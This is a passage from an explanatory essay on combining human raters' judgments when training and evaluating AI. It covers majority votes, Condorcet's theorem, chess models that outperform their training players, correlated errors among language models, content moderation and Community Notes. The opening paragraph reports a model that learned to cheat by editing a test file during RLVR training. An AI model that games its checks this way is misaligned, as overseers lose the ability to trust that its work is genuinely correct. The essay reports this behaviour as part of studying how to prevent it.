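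In a third experiment, the model had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could cheat by editing the test file. It learned to cheat when trained with RLVR. VARL raised its genuine accuracy from 20% to 60% with almost no cheating, though the demonstrations VARL used came from o4-mini instead of people, and a tenth of them included cheating.

Damani and colleagues say that multiplying the two terms makes correctness the primary objective. A wrong answer does earn nothing, but a model can still earn more by giving up some accuracy for a higher discriminator score. A model that is always correct and averages 0.3 from the discriminator earns 0.30 per attempt, while one that is correct 90% of the time and averages 0.4 earns 0.36. Bug fixing was the only one of the three experiments that combined an objective check with human demonstrations, so the finding that accuracy is maintained is based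 on a single task and a small model.

VARL imitates the variety of people's solutions only among those that pass the check, so it isn't a way to preserve raters' disagreement. On the price question, it might vary the steps, but it would never get a reward for the answer that the price hadn't changed. People could choose this design because they value human variety for its own sake or just because they want readable code.

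### When the experts' label is the wrong check

All of these methods depend on the check being right. In medicine, the check is often an expert's opinion, which can be wrong, as a 2021 study of knee pain shows. Emma Pierson and colleagues wanted to know why some groups of patients reported more knee pain than others even when radiologists had graded their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might have come from something outside the knee, or the grading might have missed something.

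*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson's team trained a neural network on data from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team used 25,049 observations from 2,877 people for training and 11,320 observations from another 1,295 people for testing. The network was mainly meant to predict the pain score the patient had reported for that knee, rather than the radiologist's grade.

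According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. Some causes of the pain were apparently visible in the X-rays, but the standard grading didn't capture them. A network trained on the experts' labels would have missed them too.

Keeping the radiologists' disagreements wouldn't have solved this, because radiologists who all applied the same grading scale correctly could agree perfectly and still miss the same signs. Pierson's team had to ask the patients instead. A pain score can't be checked like a sum or a biopsy, but patients are best placed to report their own pain. Accurately predicting the patients' reports provided a better guide to the knee than the radiologists' grades did. However, the result concerns prediction and doesn't show that anyone received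 better treatment.

Replacing expert judgments with a recorded outcome doesn't always help the group that the experts served badly. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the knee result uncommon, since machine learning more often maintains or widens existing disparities. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, which uses the knee study as its main example, also cites research on an algorithm for allocating health resources that could put Black patients at a disadvantage by relying on healthcare costs. Costs are easy to check against a bill, but if a hospital spends less on some patients than on others who are equally ill, a model can predict every bill correctly and still underestimate the care those patients need.

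## Aggregates that outperform every individual

Combining raters' answers can sometimes produce better answers than any single rater gives, even when a developer has no biopsy or test suite to check them against. Suppose three judges each answer a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 from a model that has learned the judges' split is equivalent to picking a judge at random, so it represents their disagreement faithfully but is right only 70% of the time, 8.4 percentage points less than the majority.

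### What the mathematics guarantees

Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to larger groups. If an odd number n of people vote, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Condorcet's jury theorem as applying to a choice between two options, one of which is correct regardless of what the voters think. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's accuracy then rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 92.2% of the time with eleven voters and 97.4% with twenty-one.

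Whether a majority vote beats the best individual depends heavily on whether the judges are equally able. If one judge is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the best judge alone. Weighting the votes by reliability doesn't beat her either. On the log-odds scale, her weight is 2.2 and the other two judges' weights total 0.8, so the weighted vote always matches hers.

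For estimates of quantities, an identity does similar work. Let c be the average of n estimates s₁ to sₙ, and θ the true value. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of the average equals the average individual's squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. This follows from writing each sᵢ − θ as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ) and squaring it. The cross terms cancel when summed, because the estimates' differences from their average add up to zero.

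Suppose three people guess that a jar holds 40, 50 and 75 sweets, and it holds 56. Their average guess is 55.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 256 | 225 |
| 50 | 36 | 25 |
| 75 | 361 | 400 |
| Mean of the column | 217.67 | 216.67 |

A guess drawn at random from the three has an expected squared error of 217.67. The average guess has a squared error of 217.67 − 216.67 = 1, where 216.67 is the variance of the guesses, compared with 36 for the best individual.

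The identity guarantees only that the average does at least as well as a typical member. If the jar held 51 sweets, the average would have a squared error of 16 and the person who guessed 50 would have a squared error of 1. Adding diversity doesn't reliably help either. If the highest guess were 90 instead of 75, and the jar held 56, diversity would more than double, to 466.67, but the average guess would be 60 and its squared error would rise from 1 to 16. Douven calls the identity Page's Diversity Prediction Theorem, after Scott Page, who co-wrote the simulation of diverse problem solvers. Douven points out that the identity's three terms can't vary independently, so it can't be used to show that making a crowd more diverse makes it more accurate. He cites forecasting data in which crowds with a greater spread of estimates had larger errors.

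### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. They trained small language models of 50 million parameters each to predict the next character in written records of games from the chess website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or anyone's rating. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

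Zhang and colleagues first prove that faithful imitation isn't enough. Suppose there are k players, and for each position in the training data one of them, chosen at random, supplies the move. With unlimited data, a model trained on cross-entropy reproduces the overall mixture of their moves exactly. Sampling from that mixture is the same as picking a player at random and copying what he would do. If R is the expected reward, then

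$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so at least one player does as well as the model or better. The same argument applies outside chess to any model that samples from a soft label, provided every rater contributes equally to every item.

Lowering the temperature can make a model play better than the players it was trained on. Suppose two chess players reach a position with one good move. Each plays it 40% of the time, but otherwise one makes a move that loses his queen and the other makes a move that loses a rook. A model trained on both players' moves learns a mixture of 40% good move, 30% lost queen and 30% lost rook. At temperature 1 it plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, and at temperature 0 it plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as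 a majority vote in which every recorded move counts as a vote, although here the good move needs only more votes than each of the others. If a developer had kept only each player's most frequent move, the data would have contained the two blunders but not the good move.

The experiment agreed with the theory for two of the three models. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. When the 1000 model played against the weakest Stockfish setting, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice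 rose from 23% to 30%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating. Zhang and colleagues link this to less varied data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000, less among those rated up to 1300, and least among those rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player has more consistent weaknesses.

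That is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it, especially as the players' strength and variety changed together. Another explanation is that a model this small can't exceed a rating of about 1500 without seeing the board, regardless of whose games it trains on. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They say that the effect removes errors but is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

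### Specialists and the questions they answer

The same method can work when nobody is good at everything. Suppose ten specialists take a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Each knows a different tenth of the answers and guesses the rest, so each scores 32.5% on average. On any question, the right option gets an average of 32.5% of their answers and each wrong option gets 22.5%. A model that learns these proportions and answers at temperature 0 gets every question right. But if half of the non-specialists on each question chose the same wrong option because of a shared misconception and the rest guessed, that option would get about 56% of the answers on average, and the model would get every question wrong.

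*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. The chess experiment is an example of one of them, skill denoising, in which the sources' separate errors cancel out. The researchers tested it with invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on the writing of 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

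Skill selection is less vulnerable to shared misconceptions, because it relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, so each scores 70% on an even mix of questions. If they contribute equally to every topic, a model that samples from their text also scores 70%. If each instead writes 80% of the text about their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because the doctor and the lawyer no longer contribute equally to every question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, selection works only if the expert who is better on a question tends to write more about it.

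The model in this example reproduces the text faithfully, but it doesn't represent the two people equally. On a medical question, the doctor has four times the lawyer's influence. This imbalance makes the model more accurate but somewhat less faithful to their disagreement, and it arose when people chose what to write about.

In skill generalization, a model combines facts from several sources, none of which contained them all. If one expert knows which town a singer was born in and another knows which river runs through that town, the model may be able to name the river in the singer's birthplace. The experts must know different things, but they needn't disagree about anything.

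### Varied data, uniform answers

In the chess experiment, the developer needs variety in the players' moves but has to remove it from the model's output. If all the players made the same blunder, lowering the temperature would make the model certain to repeat it. But a model that kept the players' variety when choosing its moves would play no better than their average. As with the surprisingly popular method, someone who values disagreement only because it improves accuracy should collect it and then leave it out of the answer.

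Training on majority labels would suppress the disagreement among players too early. Most positions after about the sixteenth move appear only once in the Lichess data, so there is no majority move to use as a label. The model has to pool evidence from similar positions, which it can do only if the developer keeps the individual moves in the training data.

An AI system can leave disagreement out of its answer and still show it to the user, but showing it has its own difficulties. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often a user who consults several AI advisers will see a split, with at least two advisers on each side. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user still sees a split about 61% of the time. If the advisers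 are each right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split, however many advisers there are. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. The threshold is fourteen advisers if they are each right 70% of the time, and six if they are each right 60% of the time.

A user who treats every split as a warning will therefore distrust many correct answers. The margin still matters, though. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. Sasahara and colleagues leave open how people react to such splits, and their calculation assumes independent advisers, which real AI systems rarely are.

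### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors will probably be wrong.

Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on five out of six questions, but only 20% of the time on the other sixth, where the evidence is misleading. A single judge is still right 70% of the time overall.

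| Number of judges | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, one question in six misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 83.3% |

With three judges the difference is small, but adding more judges can never raise accuracy above 83.3%, because a large group is almost certain to get each misleading question wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

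Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's conclusion with a more modest one, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Their theorem allows for misleading questions, as long as people's competence exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The judges in the table satisfy this condition because they more often have a competence of 80% than of 20%.

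Copying can remove even that advantage. In a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a version of the theorem in which each voter sometimes follows an opinion leader. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time when deciding alone. If voters follow the leader more than 28.6% of the time, each is more likely to be wrong than right whenever the leader is wrong. The majority in a very large crowd then makes the same mistakes as the leader, so it is right no more often than she is.

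### Crowds of language models

Developers now often ask several language models the same question and take the majority answer. The models answer separately, but they were trained on much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasts. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

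A standard formula converts correlation into an effective number of independent members. If N members have an average correlation of ρ, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. As the group grows, the effective number of forecasters approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so adding models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1.3.

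Asking one model repeatedly can be worse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers, so even unlimited answers are worth fewer than two independent votes. As samples are added, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. More samples can correct occasional errors, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, they make the majority more likely to be wrong.

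Differences in input help somewhat. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one underlying model in three ways to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Independent classifiers with the same accuracies would have reached about 94%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) also found smaller gains than independence would give. Its three models were each right about 82% of the time, and the majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, often because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

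Sometimes the majority is worse than the best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. As with the shared misconception in the exam, counting votes makes a tempting wrong option look well supported.

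Choosing models from different companies may not make their judgments more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors, and using a small set of trusted answers to choose a voting method.

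Trusted answers matter because agreement can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) propose using the majority vote of a panel of models as a stand-in for ground truth when people can't label a large dataset. In their test with eleven models, the vote scored 0.987 out of 1 at sorting encyclopedia entries into types, but did less well at judging why one scientific paper cites another. They don't assume that agreement makes an answer valid. They could measure these scores only because people had already labelled the test data, and a developer who needs the method won't have those labels.

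Weights learned from past outcomes can make better use of a crowd whose errors are correlated. When Douven trained a formula to combine his 15 models' forecasts, the size of a model's weight tended to reflect how independent its errors were and had almost no relation to its accuracy. Nine models received negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when one of them gave an event a higher probability. The formula may forecast well, but it does the opposite of representing those nine models, because it counts their forecasts as evidence against what they predict.

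The improvement was also modest in absolute terms. On the 94 questions that resolved after the models' training, the plain average of the forecasts had a Brier penalty of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. The best learned weights reduced the penalty to 0.241. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts did almost as well, at 0.243. It can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, so some of its success may come from staying close to 50% and not from information in the two models' forecasts.

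### Deciding with a person and a machine

A person's mistakes may overlap less with a machine's than with another person's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple rule for combining human and machine decisions. A person and a machine decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person chooses between the two answers.

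If each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and all mistakes are independent, the rule is right with probability

$$hm + h^2(1-m) + (1-h)\,m\,h$$

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are right, where both people are right and the machine is wrong, and where the machine and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. If each person and the machine are right 70% of the time, the rule's accuracy is 78.4%, the same as for three human judges. But the rule needs only 1.42 people per decision on average, while a vote that stops once two people agree needs 2.42.

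With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the rule reaches 82.6% and beats both the machine and the human majority. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, the rule reaches 86.8%, which is worse than the machine alone. The rule overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it. With no other evidence, two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are right 84.5% of the time when they agree, so letting them overrule the machine improves accuracy only if the machine is right less often than that.

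Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, it was more accurate than a three-person majority, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It also beat majorities of 15 people. In five of the six datasets, people's decisions were more similar to each other's than to the machine's, which helps explain why replacing one person with a machine improved accuracy more than adding another dozen people.

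However, the machine alone was more accurate than the rule in every dataset Berger and colleagues studied. They still recommend the rule where people won't accept full automation or the law requires human oversight, because at least one person approves every decision.

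## Content moderation

Content moderation mostly lacks outcomes that could prove raters wrong, unlike the skin lesions, forecasts and chess games in the last section. Suppose a forum bans toxic comments, defined as those likely to drive people out of a discussion. Whether a comment is toxic then depends partly on how people take it, so a classifier that ignores the people most likely to leave will make mistakes by the forum's own definition. Accurate prediction and faithful representation seem to call for the same design here.

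### Predicting each rater separately

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) was an early test of this idea. It used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 raters, to train several versions of BERT, a small language model of that period. The baseline learned only the majority label. A second version had a shared core with a separate output for each rater, and took a majority vote of its 18 predictions. A third approach trained 18 separate models.

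The table shows how well each model matched the raters' majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority considered hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| Shared core, one output per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
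| Separate model for each rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |

So even a developer who wants only the majority's answer may do better by training a model on each rater's labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because majority labels are inconsistent. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different raters, one may be labelled hateful and the other harmless, even if each rater is consistent. The separate models did worse because many raters had labelled too few posts to train a model of their own. Sharing a core avoided that problem and added less than two minutes to a training time of about 20 minutes.

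However, the improvement in F1 came from fewer false alarms. The baseline and the shared-core model labeled 1,945 posts differently. The shared-core model was correct on nearly two-thirds of them, mostly harmless posts that the baseline had flagged. Among posts the majority considered hateful, the baseline caught about 434 that the shared-core model missed, while the shared-core model caught only about 147 that the baseline missed. A platform most concerned about missing hate speech might prefer the baseline, or flag a post even when fewer than half of the predicted raters object.

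The other six tasks involved recognizing emotions in Reddit comments. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe their method as performing the same or better on all seven tasks, which slightly overstates the results. With all 82 raters, the method scored higher than the baseline on two emotions and lower on four. With only the 53 busiest raters, it scored higher on four and lower on two. The ranges mostly overlapped, so the results are best read as showing no clear difference on emotions and a modest gain on hate speech.

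Predicting individual raters' votes could also help a platform decide which posts to send to human moderators. When the 18 predicted votes were split, the real raters tended to be split too, and the model was more likely to be wrong.

### What a majority label leaves out

The same three researchers also measured how well majority labels match the raters who produced them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) scored each rater's agreement with the majority on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 82 raters who labeled disgust, 27 scored below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

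Carelessness can give an individual rater a low score, but it wouldn't explain consistent differences between social groups. In the positive-or-negative data, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics. They had no demographic information for the hate speech raters, so the result doesn't show that majority labels misrepresent Black people's views of hate speech.

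Testing a classifier against majority labels can also overstate how well it will work for its users. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed a correction. It estimates how often people contradict themselves, uses this to separate each rater's stable opinion from noise, and then compares the classifier's answer with every rater's stable opinion instead of the majority's. On a toxicity task, the correction lowered a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

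Part of such a fall is unavoidable. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and asked three native speakers of each dialect whether the comments were sexist. The three disagreed on 34.1% of comments, and on each of those the majority's answer contradicts one of the three raters. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would therefore match only 88.6% of the individual judgements, and no classifier that gives one answer per comment could match more.

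The raters were careful. Each was right on at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments, and on average they repeated 93% of their earlier answers when asked again. Yet one Moroccan rater called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% sexist, apparently because they had different thresholds for sexism.

### What newer models get wrong

Bazaid and Zubiaga used these comments to test two small Arabic models trained on majority labels, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which they only prompted. All three were wrong much more often on comments that divided the raters (30% to 45% of the time) than on comments all the raters labeled the same way (9% to 23%).

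GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the small models scored similarly overall (0.80 and 0.77) but made opposite kinds of errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 89 comments that the majority considered harmless and both small models had passed. Thirty-five of these were religious advice about modesty, such as a comment telling another woman that the hijab is an obligation. The small models missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, many of them sweeping claims about women inside longer comments. A platform couldn't tell from the overall scores alone whether its system was more likely to suppress religious discussion or to let sexism through.

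Disagreement doesn't explain all these errors. All three raters had labelled 23 of the 35 comments about modesty "not sexist", and all three had labelled 35 of the 73 comments that the small models missed "sexist". But keeping individual votes shows which errors are serious. Among the comments that at least one system got wrong, Bazaid and Zubiaga found 19 derogatory generalizations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". One of the three raters had dissented on 14 of them, so a model that flagged any of those 14 would have agreed with that rater but been scored as wrong.

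They also retrained the small models either on soft labels or with one output per rater. Neither method clearly changed how well the models matched the majority label in any of 16 comparisons. Soft labels usually moved predictions closer to the raters on divisive comments and further from them on unanimous ones, as would happen if the models had simply become less confident about everything.

None of the models could reliably predict which comments would divide people. The best had a 67% chance of ranking a divisive comment above a unanimous one, compared with about 60% for a simple program based only on which words a comment contains. This makes it harder to use predicted disagreement to decide which comments human moderators should review. It also weakens the case that preserving disagreement makes a classifier more accurate. In these experiments, preserving disagreement had no clear effect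 on accuracy.

### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Developers also use toxicity ratings to train chatbots. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and on average their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

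Men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did. The 18% refers to odds, so if a woman had a 50% chance of calling a reply toxic, a similar man would have about a 45% chance. Race, politics, age and country made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, though Black participants rated replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, as did conservatives compared with liberals.

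Ali and colleagues then trained seven small language models on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings produced scores 0.035 lower than training on men's, but the way they combined the ratings had a larger effect.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
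| Most common rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the most common one. They conclude that disagreement contains a meaningful signal and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

The results don't show that preserving disagreement caused the improvement. Averaging worked almost as well, even though it hides disagreement, because ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The poor performance of majority voting has a simpler explanation. When three people choose from five options, they often pick three different ones, and Ali and colleagues broke these ties at random. The "majority" rating is then just one person's rating, which may be why majority voting and using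 one rating per reply had similar results. The amount of data may also have mattered. Using every rating provides about three times as many examples as using one per reply, while requiring full agreement leaves only about one reply in seven.

A less toxic chatbot isn't necessarily a more representative one. A chatbot that gave only bland answers could get a perfect toxicity score without reflecting anyone's view of which content is acceptable. The study is good evidence that developers shouldn't reduce a few five-point ratings to a majority vote, but it doesn't measure whether a moderation system makes better decisions.

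### One post that divides a platform

Suppose a post mocks an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of users, with a phrase that outsiders often don't recognise. If 80% of the minority and about 17% of everyone else find the post abusive, then 20% of all users do.

Suppose 20% of a platform's users object to a post, including 80% of a minority group that makes up 5% of users. If the platform asks three random users and keeps the majority label, there is a 90% chance that the label will say the post is fine, and an 86% chance that none of the three belongs to the minority. A soft label, which records the share of raters who gave each answer, would show the 20% if it were based on many random users, but not the 80%. A model that predicts each rater's answer separately could show both figures if its raters include enough members of the minority.

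The platform must still either keep the post or remove it. It could lower its threshold and remove anything that 15% of users find abusive, but that would also remove blunt criticism of a governing party if 15% of users were loyal enough to call it abuse. Removing the post with a probability of 20% would match the spread of opinion, but one copy might disappear while an identical one stayed up. As with the joke, the 20% is only the share of users who find the post abusive, so collecting more votes wouldn't settle whether it is.

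*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to make the choice explicit. The system models every rater in a dataset, then lets the platform specify a jury, such as one in which half the members are women. It selects modelled raters who fit the description and predicts their verdict. Practitioners who designed their own juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

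The makeup of the jury almost entirely determines whether the post about the minority is removed. If twelve jurors judge independently, and the platform removes a post when at least seven call it abusive, the chances of removal are as follows.

| Jury | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 12 random users | 0.4% |
| 6 from the minority, 6 others | 30% |
| 8 from the minority, 4 others | 68% |
| 12 from the minority | 98% |

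The platform could build all four juries from the same perfectly accurate predictions of what each person thinks, so it can't decide which jury to use by improving its model.

One answer is to give most weight to the people a post targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that first predicts which group a text targets and then estimates how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than their baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much ratings would vary. With such a model, a platform can estimate the targeted group's opinion of millions of posts, even if few of its members are in the original panel.

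The minority is more likely to recognise the coded phrase, as standpoint theory would predict, and its members suffer most of the harm. Both are good reasons for letting its members decide. But suppose another post accuses the leaders of a small church of fraud, and 80% of the church's members find it abusive, compared with 20% of all users. The numbers are identical, yet letting the members decide would allow them to suppress criticism. The platform therefore needs something other than the ratings to distinguish the two posts, such as a rule that protects people from insults about their ethnicity but doesn't protect leaders from accusations about their conduct.

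The platform could also count only the views of people likely to see the post. In a forum where seven in ten readers belong to the minority, 61% of readers would find it abusive, so even a simple majority rule would remove it. The same post could stay up elsewhere on the platform. This approach is reasonable if moderation is meant to keep discussions pleasant for those taking part, but less so if it is meant to stop the phrase from spreading among people who don't yet recognise it as an insult.

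Anyone who thinks users are owed an equal say will find it hard to protect the minority here, because if each user has one vote, the post stays up by four to one. Protecting the minority requires either giving its members extra votes on this post or adopting a rule in advance that the majority can't override. So accuracy and representation are both reasons to ask the minority what it thinks, but neither determines how much weight its answer should get.

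### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to posts that may be misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The post itself stays up.

The main formula in X's published algorithm predicts how rater u will rate note n:

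$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers these positions from the pattern of ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that a shared viewpoint doesn't explain, and it generally has to reach 0.40 before X shows the note.

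Suppose 80 raters belong to one political camp and 20 to the other. In the larger camp 90% like a partisan note, but only 10% do in the smaller. A drier note appeals to 65% of each camp. A simple vote would favor the partisan note, 74% to 65%. But if the camps sit at +1 and −1 on the scale, and all raters are equally generous, the partisan note has 50% shared approval, with partisanship adding 40 points in the larger camp and subtracting 40 in the smaller. The drier note ranks higher because its shared approval is 65%, with no partisan component.

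Agreement between the camps is evidence that a note is good, for the same reason that agreement between independent judges is. People may approve a bad note because they want to see their opponents corrected, but those opponents are unlikely to approve it too. Agreement is not good evidence if both camps share a misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds.

Notes that pass the test seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. In a *JAMA* study, Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) judged about 97% of a sample of 205 published notes on that subject to be accurate. Vaccines are a favorable case because volunteers have plenty of published research to cite.

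The larger problem is that many notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group highly critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. For 209 of the posts (74%), X had not shown those notes to all users. In 2025, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed about 1.76 million notes and found that more than 90% had never reached the public. Many of those were probably rightly withheld, since volunteers also write notes that are wrong or unnecessary. The 74% figure is therefore better evidence that useful notes go unpublished, even though it comes from a small sample that a campaign group selected.

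High accuracy and low coverage partly have the same cause. If 85% of one camp but only 25% of the other approve of an accurate note about an election, its shared approval is 55%, well below the drier note's 65%. The rule therefore tends to block notes on the most divisive subjects, where false claims may do the most damage. X could show more notes by lowering the threshold, but more of them would be partisan.

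Like the surprisingly popular method, Community Notes uses disagreement among its raters without showing it to readers. But it does let a small camp block notes that only the large camp likes.

A similar rule for removing posts would give the ethnic minority more influence than a simple vote if the platform treated the minority and everyone else as two camps. The combined share calling the post abusive would then be about 48%, not 20%. But an algorithm like X's might not find those camps, because it identifies the viewpoints that best explain ratings across the whole platform, which may be political left and right. If the minority's members were spread across both, the 80% of them who call the post abusive would barely change either camp's overall rating.

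## Predicting preferences, emotions and opinions

Predicting how people will answer a survey question is easier than deciding whether to remove a post, because the researcher only wants to know what people think, while a platform must also decide whose objections count. Accuracy and faithful representation seem to be the same goal here, since the correct forecast for a group that splits 70/30 is 70/30. Whether a model produces that forecast depends on which judgements its developer uses as the target and what she rewards.

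### The spread of answers as the correct target

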